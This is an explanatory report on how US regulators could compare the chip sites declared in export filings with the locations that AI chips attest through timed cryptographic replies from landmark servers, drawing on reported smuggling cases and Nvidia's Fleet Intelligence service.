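# Comparing Declared AI Chip Sites with the Locations Chips Attest

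## Why a regulator would want two records of where a chip is

AI chips are the processors that companies install in data centres, often by the thousand, to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Most of those discussed here are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. The United States restricts where the most advanced AI chips may go and who may have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces those restrictions, and to do so it needs some idea of where the chips are after they are sold.

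A regulator could get an idea of where a chip is in two ways. Someone can state in a filing where the chip is or will be, or a server at a known place can exchange messages with the chip, check its identity and time the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Reconciliation means comparing the filing and the measurement for the same chip on the same date.

The controls date from October 2022. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes their aim as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for military and civilian frontier AI. In its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, BIS justifies the controls by saying that advanced models could help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction, run cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

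That rule also gives a fair idea of BIS's current concerns. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. None of these countries is an adversary, but BIS requires the licence because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in all five. Sales to buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting conditions. Exporters also need a licence for any destination in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

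Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. A chip can pass to a forbidden owner without leaving its rack, which is partly why BIS regulates transfers within a country. A chip's presence in China does not prove diversion either. Washington still allows sales to China of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips, case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), although Nvidia has stopped selling it there. To tell whether a chip is in the wrong place, a regulator has to check its export authorisation, because no measurement of the chip can show what that document allows.

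### From the designer to the data centre

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, and factories mostly outside the United States make them. Server builders, including large ones such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, put the chips into servers. Some data-centre operators buy directly from the chip designer or the server builder, while others buy at the end of a longer chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces that chain through a handful of big distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, to small resellers who are much more scattered around the world.

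Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that each of these sales opens an opportunity for smuggling. Foreign manufacture makes smuggling harder to stop, since US police have little chance to notice or stop a shipment that never enters the United States.

Grunewald described the usual smuggling method to Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then vanishes. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into data-centre racks. This is hard to catch because the first export can look entirely in order, and its paperwork may even be accurate about where the chips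 landed. The violation comes afterwards, in a sale that nobody reports to BIS.

The law gives BIS only partial help with that later step. Once a distributor or reseller has sold a chip on, Nvidia and the server builders bear no responsibility for what happens to it unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. But warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, which a company may not avoid by choosing not to look. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but tracing a chip through a foreign company requires access to its books and perhaps a visit to its premises. Avellar and Grunewald think this may be impractical without a formal arrangement with the government concerned.

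BIS already holds licence applications and export filings that list quantities and end users, so it can add up how many chips a customer has received over the years. But that total only covers shipments. It could show that a company has received 4,000 chips since 2024, but not whether 4,000 or 400 of them are still in the building.

BIS has few people to send on inspections. Avellar and Grunewald attribute its difficulties largely to a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. For now, the agency finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' self-reports, and checks on end users overseas. These methods sometimes work, as a series of indictments shows, but Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally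 in 2024 and 2025.

Feldgoise doesn't expect any system to stop all smuggling. The realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, and BIS needs a cheap way to tell which of a great many chips are worth inspecting. Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared the cost of physical inspections with that of timed messages to chips in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the messages did. This result depends on the costs and detection rates the researchers assumed, but it held across the whole range they tried. They still want inspections to be used for following up on leads.

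### A statement by a person, a measurement of a device

A chip's declared site is the place where, according to a filing by an exporter or owner, the chip is or will be installed. The filing names a company, an address and a date, and gives BIS a party to question, a building to visit and a legal permission to compare with the facts. But it is reliable only if whoever filed it was honest and somebody updates it when things change. Avellar and Grunewald point out that companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure ownership structures. They rate document checks on their own as useful only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

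The measurement relies on a unique cryptographic key that each advanced AI chip already contains. The chip can use this key to prove its identity to another machine, which engineers call attestation. A landmark (a trusted server at a known place) sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that depends on its key. The landmark records the round-trip time. Since no signal travels faster than light, this time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark. The chip's attested location is the region where it could be, given this limit.

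The result is current and doesn't depend on the owner's word, but it is imprecise. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, as Voltgrid News reports in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method also works only on a chip that is installed, switched on and connected to a network, so a chip crated in a warehouse gives no reading.

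Suppose a reseller exports a server to a company in Kuala Lumpur and files the address of a data centre there. Eight months later the company quietly sells the server, which ends up in Shenzhen, in southern China, some 2,500 kilometres away. The filing was accurate when the reseller made it, but it still gives the Kuala Lumpur address. A landmark in Hong Kong then receives a reply from one of the server's chips so quickly that the chip must be within 300 kilometres. The chip therefore cannot be in Kuala Lumpur, which gives BIS a lead without an informant.

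If the company instead sold the server, without moving it, to a buyer to whom BIS would have refused a licence, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would get the same reply as before, because neither the chip's key nor its distance would have changed. Transformer considers it an advantage that the technique would not expose the data a chip is processing, and customers will presumably agree. But the same limit means BIS gets no information about who is using the chip. It would learn of the new owner only from a filing, or from an investigation that starts from one.

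The measurement alone also would not tell an inspector which building to visit. If the Kuala Lumpur landmark can establish only that the chip is within 400 kilometres, the attested location includes Singapore and parts of Malaysia, Sumatra and southern Thailand. A licence for one of these four countries does not cover the others.

Honest, up-to-date filings would leave little for a measurement to add, but people who divert chips have a reason to file falsely. Even a perfect measurement would not replace the filings, because a landmark can establish that a certain chip is near Kuala Lumpur but not whether it should be there. Avellar and Grunewald raise the same problem with inspections, since an inspector needs a record of which chips should be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there.

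In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald recount it, dummy servers stood in for equipment already shipped to China. The dummies didn't work, but they carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm while the inspectors were there. An inspector who compared the stickers with the paperwork would have found that they matched, even though the real equipment was gone. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming them with cryptographic proof from a powered-on chip, which a dummy can't provide because it has no key.

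### What exists in December 2026

BIS has parts of the paper record. Exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave, licence applicants name their end users, and since 19 November sellers who rely on the exemption for US-headquartered buyers in the five newly restricted countries must also report. The closest thing to a current inventory comes from the Data Center Validated End User programme, whose members must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The ordinary record-keeping rules don't require such logs.

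The vendor controls the measurement. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (young companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses network delay along with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. Faisal writes that the software can track processors for US government audits, which is useful, but auditing a company's system gives a regulator much less than holding a standing record itself.

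Congress may go further within weeks. Political Wire reported in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence package. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require some check on where exported AI chips are. According to Faisal's account of 4 December, Scott's approval was the last the bills needed to join the package, and congressional leaders had not yet released the text.

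Even if it passes, the act might not produce a measurement of where chips are. As drafted, it would accept inspections of facilities, statements by companies or timed signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). (The article calls the company statements "attestations", but they are filings and involve no cryptography.) The Commerce Department would choose among these methods. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

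Nobody has a general registry that lists each exported AI chip with its owner and declared site, and matches the entry to an attested location. Avellar and Grunewald propose part of one, a central BIS list of serial numbers and owners, and they mention registering chips at specific locations to make timing checks harder to cheat. They would like the list to include chips that foreign companies re-export, but concede that this needs cooperation from those companies and their governments, which may not be available everywhere. Entries for re-exported chips would therefore be the hardest to get, and BIS needs them most because it now loses track of chips when they are re-exported.

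## What a filing declares: owner, address, site and date

The paperwork for a single shipment of AI chips can easily contain five different places, and only one of them is the right one to compare with a measurement. For reconciliation, the declared site has to be a particular building or campus, with a date from which the chip is there and an identifiable person who says so. It needn't be any finer than that, since timing a chip's reply cannot tell one hall of a data centre from the next. (An inspector would still want the hall number.)

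### One purchase, five places

Suppose a company with its registered office in central Singapore orders 250 servers, containing 2,000 GPUs, for a data centre in Cyberjaya, just south of Kuala Lumpur. A server builder in Taiwan assembles them, invoices the Singapore office and flies them to a freight forwarder's warehouse beside Kuala Lumpur airport. A few weeks later, trucks take them to Cyberjaya, where technicians install them in Hall 3.

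The declared site is the Cyberjaya data centre, and the servers run in Hall 3. The registered office is in Singapore, which is also the billing country. The consignee's warehouse is at the airport, and the country of ultimate destination is Malaysia.

If a clerk wrongly enters the Singapore office as the site, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur that places the chips within 100 kilometres will contradict the entry, because Singapore is about 300 kilometres away. BIS then has 2,000 chips flagged even though they are where their owner meant them to be. If the clerk enters the airport warehouse, no measurement would expose the mistake, because the warehouse is about 20 kilometres from Cyberjaya, and an inspector might go there and find it empty. If the clerk enters only "Malaysia", the company could sell the servers to anyone in the country and move them to the buyer without contradicting the record.

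Singapore companies run data centres in Malaysia. One of them, Megaspeed, appears in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a chip-smuggling estimate by the research group Epoch AI. But shipments from Singapore to Malaysia also appear in criminal cases. According to Pacific Forum, Singapore police arrested three men for illegally selling servers with Nvidia chips that later went to Malaysia. A Singapore invoice for a Malaysian delivery is therefore weak evidence of whether the sale was legal.

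The owner's address still matters for export licensing. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence if the end user is outside China but it or a parent company is headquartered in China. A registered office in Singapore doesn't rule this out, since the parent could be in Shanghai. So a useful record needs the owner's details and the site in separate fields.

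### Which filing records which place

| Filing | What it covers | Places it records | How it identifies chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Export Information | One shipment leaving the United States | Consignee's address, country of ultimate destination | Quantities |
| Licence application | A proposed sale | Addresses of the buyer, consignees and end user | Quantities |
| End-user statement | The recipient's intended use of the goods | The recipient's address, usually the country of use | Quantities at most |
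| Bill of lading or air waybill | One journey | Delivery address | Description of the cargo |
| Data Center Validated End User report | An operator's holdings, twice a year | Specific data centres | Quantities and types |

Exporters submit Electronic Export Information through the government's Automated Export System, which issues a transaction number as proof of filing. Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can read the filing but the public cannot. Exporters file only when goods leave the United States, so the filing misses AI chips in servers that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, as in the Cyberjaya example.

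For licence applications, BIS's rules distinguish the purchaser, any intermediate consignee such as a freight forwarder, the ultimate consignee who receives the goods, and the end user. eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, current to 17 July 2026, still lists provisions on the parties to a transaction and the consignee's statement, and an appendix for additional end users. But an end user is a company, and its address on a form may be its office. Unless BIS or the exporter asks where the machines will run, an application for the Cyberjaya servers could truthfully give a Singapore address for the end user and never mention Cyberjaya.

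Many chips already in Malaysia may have no licence application, because BIS extended its licence requirement to the country only on 19 November. Where an application exists, it describes a plan, and the buyer may change data centres before the servers arrive, so somebody has to confirm the installation afterwards.

BIS expects exporters to look at the destination. Kharon, which sells compliance data, describes BIS guidance with 11 warning signs and seven steps for checking a buyer. The checks include whether the delivery address is residential and whether the data centre can run the chips. A careful exporter would therefore often learn the site, but may keep that information in its own compliance files.

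Avellar and Grunewald propose that an auditor, the exporter or BIS match the licence to the carrier's tracking data, the waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving reports. BIS has the authority to do this, though they say it is unclear how systematically it does so. The match would confirm that the right number of crates reached the right consignee, but not what happened to them afterwards. When a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, its Taiwanese builder, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). The server could have reached Malaysia and then been moved to Shanghai.

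### The Validated End User rules on paper and in practice

The Data Center Validated End User programme comes closest to recording a declared site. BIS vets an operator in advance, and exporters can then supply it without a separate licence for each sale. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* explains that the authorisation is for specific data centres. The operator may move chips within a country only to another of its own authorised locations. Applicants must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials, according to the rule text on CustomsMobile.

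BIS created the programme in October 2024 with *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the rule that Avellar and Grunewald cite for the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader framework for chip exports, added detail. BIS's guidelines for that rule call for a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" every 1 February and 1 August. Operators would report the chips they had bought, transferred, installed, or received but not yet installed, and account for any loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. They would keep their records for five years.

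This is much closer to an inventory than anything an exporter files, but it has two weaknesses for reconciliation. First, the guidelines ask for quantities and types but not serial numbers, so an operator could correctly report 2,000 chips in Cyberjaya and BIS still wouldn't know which 2,000. Second, the guidelines are oddly drafted and, read literally, ask for a count of installed chips only for data centres in a short list of close US allies, which doesn't include Malaysia. A separate total of the operator's computing power covers more countries, but only as an aggregate.

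The legal status of these guidelines is also unusual. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the rescission (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). GAO said the decision not to enforce the rule had in practice suspended its reporting requirements.

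BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the framework on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The January 2025 guidelines were still in the regulations in late August, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. So the 2024 programme survives, and Avellar and Grunewald treat its logs and reports as current duties. But Commerce has chosen not to enforce the rule requiring more detailed reports, so a regulator shouldn't count on having them.

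### Why shipments don't add up to an inventory

To turn its totals of chips shipped into an inventory, BIS would also need the subtractions:

chips on site = chips received − chips sold or moved away − chips lost, scrapped or out for repair

Declared chip sites come mostly from export filings. Even a lawful sale of the chips to another company in the same country may not lead to a new filing with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

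The difference can be large. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, about 50,000 fewer than the company had imported.

Ordinary wear can explain few of the missing 50,000 chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, whose staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 136,000 would lose roughly 600 a year. Chips in crates or at sites Nvidia didn't visit could explain more, and under Epoch AI's model Megaspeed may have diverted none. But there is another reason for suspicion: two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang,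 according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That report doesn't by itself show that those chips were among the missing 50,000, which would be hard to establish without serial numbers.

Malaysia has started to collect some of the missing records of chips leaving the country. In 2025 Washington asked it to monitor every Nvidia shipment, so that servers would not, in the trade minister's words, "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune (2025)). Later that year Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips. The authorities can learn from a permit application that chips are about to leave, which they can't learn from an import record.

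Smugglers can avoid the permit by describing the cargo as something else. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport whose papers described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Customs later intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million, labelled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). If either shipment had got through, the records would have shown no AI chips leaving.

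### Registries, transfer notices and the fields they need

A registry would replace these separate filings with one current entry per chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that each entry might contain a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, and its "deployment location or country". The "or" means that an entry could give only a country. Such an entry can reveal a move from Malaysia to China, but it has no declared site.

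IAPS uses mobile phones as an example of checking a device's identity remotely. Every phone has an identification number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a register of stolen phones. The example suggests that the number of chips needn't be an obstacle, but it is only a partial precedent, because a phone register doesn't need to record where each phone should be.

Avellar and Grunewald want their registry mainly for random spot checks. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chip was in another country would struggle to get it there in time. These checks need only a serial number and a contact for each chip, so BIS could build a complete registry for them without recording the sites it would need to compare with measured locations.

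A registry also has to keep up with moves. The unenforced 2025 guidelines would have some multinational operators notify BIS 60 days before transferring chips between countries, which gives BIS time to object. A transfer within one country would not trigger this notice and would be reported only in the next half-yearly report, so a chip that moved on 2 February might keep its old entry until August. For reconciliation, a short notice period for each change of building would be more useful than a long one for transfers between countries.

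At a minimum, an entry that BIS could compare with a measurement would need these fields:

- A chip identifier that somebody can link to the chip's cryptographic key. A server's serial number won't do by itself, because one server may contain eight GPUs and a technician can replace any of them.
- The coordinates of the site, or a facility code that leads to them. A company name and postal address are too easy to confuse with an office.
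- The custody status, meaning whether the chip is in transit, in storage, installed, under repair or retired. Without it, BIS cannot tell whether to expect a reply from the chip.
- The date from which the entry is true, which may be weeks before the date on which the owner files it.
- A responsible person who can answer questions and correct mistakes, preferably someone at the company that has the chip now and not only the one that first exported it.

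The Cyberjaya servers would need 2,000 such entries, each with the data centre's coordinates and the status "installed" from the day the technicians finished. The Singapore address would go in the owner's details. None of this is technically hard, though entries for re-exported chips would still depend on foreign cooperation. Malaysia says it is working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*), but a shared register would require closer cooperation than that.

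### When two declarations disagree

Filings can also contradict each other before anyone checks a chip's location. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, points out this $3.2 billion gap.

One possible explanation for the mismatch is smuggling. A smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs, which would demand a permit, but less reason to lie on arrival in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal, according to Epoch AI. The same servers would then appear as components, or not at all, in Malaysia's figures and as servers in China's. The two airport and cargo seizures fit this pattern, at least in their false labels.

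Trade statistics often disagree, but two common causes don't come close to explaining a sixfold difference over two years. Goods can leave in one year and arrive in the next. Importing countries also usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries usually don't. For that to explain the difference, freight would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers.

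Classification might account for more, since one customs office could in good faith record a half-finished server as a computer part and the other as a server. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* explains that trade data doesn't count a chip inside a finished product as a chip, so the category depends on what product, if any, contains the chip when it crosses the border.

The innocent explanation most likely to account for the whole gap is that the two countries recorded different things. Statistical offices generally list imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shanghai, China can record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and both entries are correct. The Singapore invoices raise the same problem with addresses.

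Many servers contain no advanced AI chips, and until April 2025 Nvidia could sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier controls. Some of the $3.8 billion could therefore be lawful trade, even if Malaysia failed to record it.

An analyst could test the Hong Kong explanation by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and other trading hubs were large enough to fill the gap. Smuggling would look more likely if they were too small, but even exports large enough to reconcile the figures might be illegal. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of $3.2 billion, though Kondi counted only chips that the records named explicitly.

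Juniewicz's wording, "consistent with", is about as strong as the totals allow. The totals are a good reason to examine Malaysian server exporters more closely, but they don't identify any individual chip, so BIS could not use them to decide which chips to measure.

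## What a chip attests: a region, at a moment

IAPS calls timing a chip's replies the "delay-based" approach, and thinks chip designers could probably add it through software alone. It estimates that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### From a reply time to a distance

One reading takes four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before, and starts timing.
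2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops timing when the signature arrives, then checks it against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The landmark halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond.

The result is the distance bound, the greatest distance from the landmark at which the chip could have been:

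distance bound (km) = round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2 × 200

Every millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the bound on the chip's distance from the landmark. The random number prevents anyone from answering with an old signature. The signature shows that the reply came from the right chip, as long as nobody has extracted its key. IAPS leaves much of the cryptographic design to later work, including where the keys would be stored and which protocol the chip and landmark would use.

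Halving the round-trip time still gives a valid upper limit on the distance if the reply takes a different route. Suppose the message takes 2 ms to reach the chip and the reply takes 6 ms. Light travels 400 km through fibre in 2 ms, so the chip can be at most 400 km away. Halving the 8 ms total gives a limit of 800 km, which is looser than necessary but still correct.

Only the landmark needs an accurate clock. In another version of the method, the chip timestamps its message and the landmark measures only the one-way travel time. The regulator would then have to trust the chip's clock too, and a one-millisecond error would shift the bound by 200 km.

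The landmark's clock keeps running while the chip computes its signature, so a chip that needs 3 ms to sign adds 300 km to its distance bound. A regulator could subtract the shortest time that chip model can take to sign. Subtracting a typical time would be risky, because the bound for an unusually fast chip might then exclude its true location.

### Tokyo and Shanghai, timed from Osaka

IAPS gives an example in which a Japanese company buys a controlled AI chip. In one version, the company installs the chip in central Tokyo. In the other, it resells the chip to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka in both versions, and the example uses real average reply times between data centres in these cities.

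| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| One-way time to Osaka | 4.665 ms | 24.24 ms |
| Round-trip time | 9.33 ms | 48.48 ms |
| Distance bound at 200 km per ms | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Distance bound at 300 km per ms | about 1,400 km | about 7,270 km |
| Actual distance from Osaka | about 400 km | about 1,360 km |

At the speed of light in fibre, the Tokyo chip must be within 933 km of Osaka. That circle takes in most of Japan, nearly all of South Korea and part of North Korea. IAPS dismisses North Korea because its internet connections are so poor that a chip there would be very unlikely to answer in under 5 ms. This judgement about networks is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the formula. China is just outside the circle. Its nearest corner, where it meets Russia and North Korea, is about 950 km from Osaka.

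The bound for the Shanghai chip is 4,848 km. A circle that size reaches Thailand and contains all of Japan and most of China, so the reading excludes neither China nor Tokyo. IAPS concludes that a regulator should investigate. An investigation seems reasonable if the owner says the chip is in Tokyo, since chips there normally answer Osaka about five times faster. But the suspicion then depends on knowing the normal response time, and a chip that really is in Tokyo could produce the same reading over a slow route.

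A quick reply proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. A regulator can therefore use the method to show that a chip is not in China, but would need a landmark close to the chip to show that it is in China.

### What changes at the speed of light in a vacuum

The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to ordinary fibre-optic cable. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply that went partly by radio could come from farther away than the fibre formula allows. A regulator can avoid this error by using 300 instead of 200, because nothing travels faster than light, but every distance bound then grows by half.

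In the Osaka example, using the vacuum figure raises the Tokyo chip's bound from 933 to about 1,400 km, which is just far enough to include Shanghai. The regulator can then no longer exclude China, even though the chip's location and reply time haven't changed. IAPS tried the vacuum figure on real reply times and expects it to often fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps in more than half of cases. It therefore uses the fibre figure and keeps the vacuum figure as a fallback in case faster links become a serious problem.

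Using a closer landmark would help more than debating which signal speed to assume. If a landmark in Tokyo got a reply from the chip in 2 ms, the chip would have to be within 300 km, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. That would rule out China, whose nearest point is more than 1,000 km from Tokyo.

IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks at most would cover the whole world. Regions far from any restricted country, such as South America or Australia, would need only a few each. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need them closer together, with roughly one for each big city or subregion.

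### Several bounds, one region

With more than one landmark, the attested location is the area where all the circles overlap. Suppose one of the GPUs in Cyberjaya answers landmarks in Kuala Lumpur, Penang and Singapore in 4, 5 and 5 ms. At the fibre speed, the GPU is at most 400 km from the first landmark and 500 km from each of the other two.

The Kuala Lumpur circle alone includes Singapore and parts of southern Thailand and Sumatra. Singapore is about 600 km from Penang, so the Penang reading excludes it, and the Singapore reading excludes Thailand. That leaves the middle of Peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra, in Indonesia.

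An extra landmark can't make the region larger. The chip is inside every circle if the assumed speed is right, and a landmark that gets a slow reply only adds a wide circle that may exclude nothing. If two circles don't overlap, something is wrong with the measurement. Somebody may have entered the wrong coordinates for a landmark, or part of a route may be faster than fibre, and the regulator should find out which before questioning the chip's owner.

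Researchers have also built algorithms that use typical network delays to estimate a chip's most likely location within such a region. IAPS cites recent work with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. But half the errors in such a test are larger than the median, so an estimate can misplace a chip whose owner declared its location correctly. A distance bound avoids this error as long as the assumed speed is right. An estimate would be more useful to an inspector choosing between two cities, while a bound would give BIS stronger evidence to contradict an owner's filing.

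CSET's best-case accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) would be hard to achieve. For the fibre formula to give that distance, the whole exchange, including the time the chip spends signing, would have to take less than a third of a millisecond.

Enforcing export controls often requires much less precision. IAPS distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from the narrower task of showing that it isn't in a restricted country. The 933 km circle around Osaka excludes China, even though it is far too large for finding a data centre in Tokyo.

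### The statement behind the map

The Tokyo reading itself shows only that the holder of this chip's key answered the Osaka landmark within 9.33 milliseconds, at this time on this date. The 933 km figure is inferred from that response time, using an assumed speed and the landmark's coordinates. A regulator should therefore store the raw response time along with the region, so that somebody can redo the calculation if the speed or the coordinates turn out to be wrong.

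The reading places the chip within a circle with a radius of 933 km, which covers about 2.7 million square kilometres, roughly seven times the area of Japan. It doesn't give an address or identify the chip's owner or use.

The reading also covers only one GPU. If one of the eight GPUs in a server answers, the other seven are probably beside it, but a technician may have removed some of them. To account for all eight, the landmark has to get a signed reply from each.

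Readings also go out of date quickly. A cargo plane can fly from Tokyo to Shanghai in about three hours, so a chip that answered from Japan on Monday could be running in China by Wednesday. Regular readings would shorten the time a move could go unnoticed. They would also give each chip a baseline. If a chip that normally answers in 9 ms began to take 48 ms, somebody might have moved it. IAPS credits this idea to the researcher Lennart Heim, and cautions that a change in the data centre's network connection could cause the same increase.

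### Satellites and internet addresses

A satellite receiver, such as a GPS unit, would locate a chip much more precisely, usually to within 3 to 100 metres, according to IAPS. Mobile networks can locate a phone to within about 50 to 500 metres in most cities, using nearby masts. Either would be precise enough to identify a data centre, and sometimes the building.

Both are hard to use with AI chips. The chip, or something attached to it, would need an antenna, and data centres are full of metal and radio interference. The larger problem is that a satellite receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the regulator has to trust equipment in the owner's possession.

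Looking up a chip's internet address needs no antenna. The regulator checks a database for where the network provider uses the address from which the chip connects. Such databases are usually more accurate for countries than for cities. They also give the location of the network connection, which may be in a different place from the chip. The owner chooses the connection, so the regulator again depends on the owner's honesty. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired draft for an internet standard, rejects address lookup for sensitive uses partly for this reason.

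With a timed reply, the regulator relies on its own landmark, the secrecy of the chip's key and an assumption about the speed of signals, rather than on a position reported by the owner. An owner with enough money and skill might still distort the result, but IAPS expects this to be considerably harder than faking a satellite position. IAPS thinks the less secure methods may be good enough for a company with little to gain from cheating and a reputation to lose. A regulator could reasonably accept a satellite position from such a company to narrow down a region already established by timing.

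### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to such a system now in use, although Nvidia first presented it as a maintenance tool. In December 2025 Nvidia announced an opt-in service that data-centre operators would install themselves to monitor power use, temperature, errors and idle capacity. It would only read data from the GPUs and could not change their settings. Nvidia said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors.

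Unnamed sources said that month that the software could also indicate which country a chip was operating in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. It would do so partly from the time a chip took to communicate with servers run by Nvidia, which would in effect serve as landmarks, according to TechInformed's summary of the original Reuters report.

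Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026. An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud service. In its launch post, Nvidia describes how the service checks a GPU's identity and integrity. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, and the GPU signs them using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator asks.

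The signed check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service also monitors three older ones, Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper, but without cryptographic proof of which chip is responding. Hopper includes the H100 and the H200, so many of the chips that BIS worries about lack this proof. The limitation may be in the software more than the hardware, since IAPS thought in 2024 that the H100's security features could probably support location checks.

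The launch post describes the integrity check in some detail but doesn't describe any measurement of where a GPU is. Nvidia's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*, list a field for location and another for the location of a "compute zone", but don't explain how the software fills in either one. EconoTimes reported the use of network delay, which fits the earlier Reuters account.

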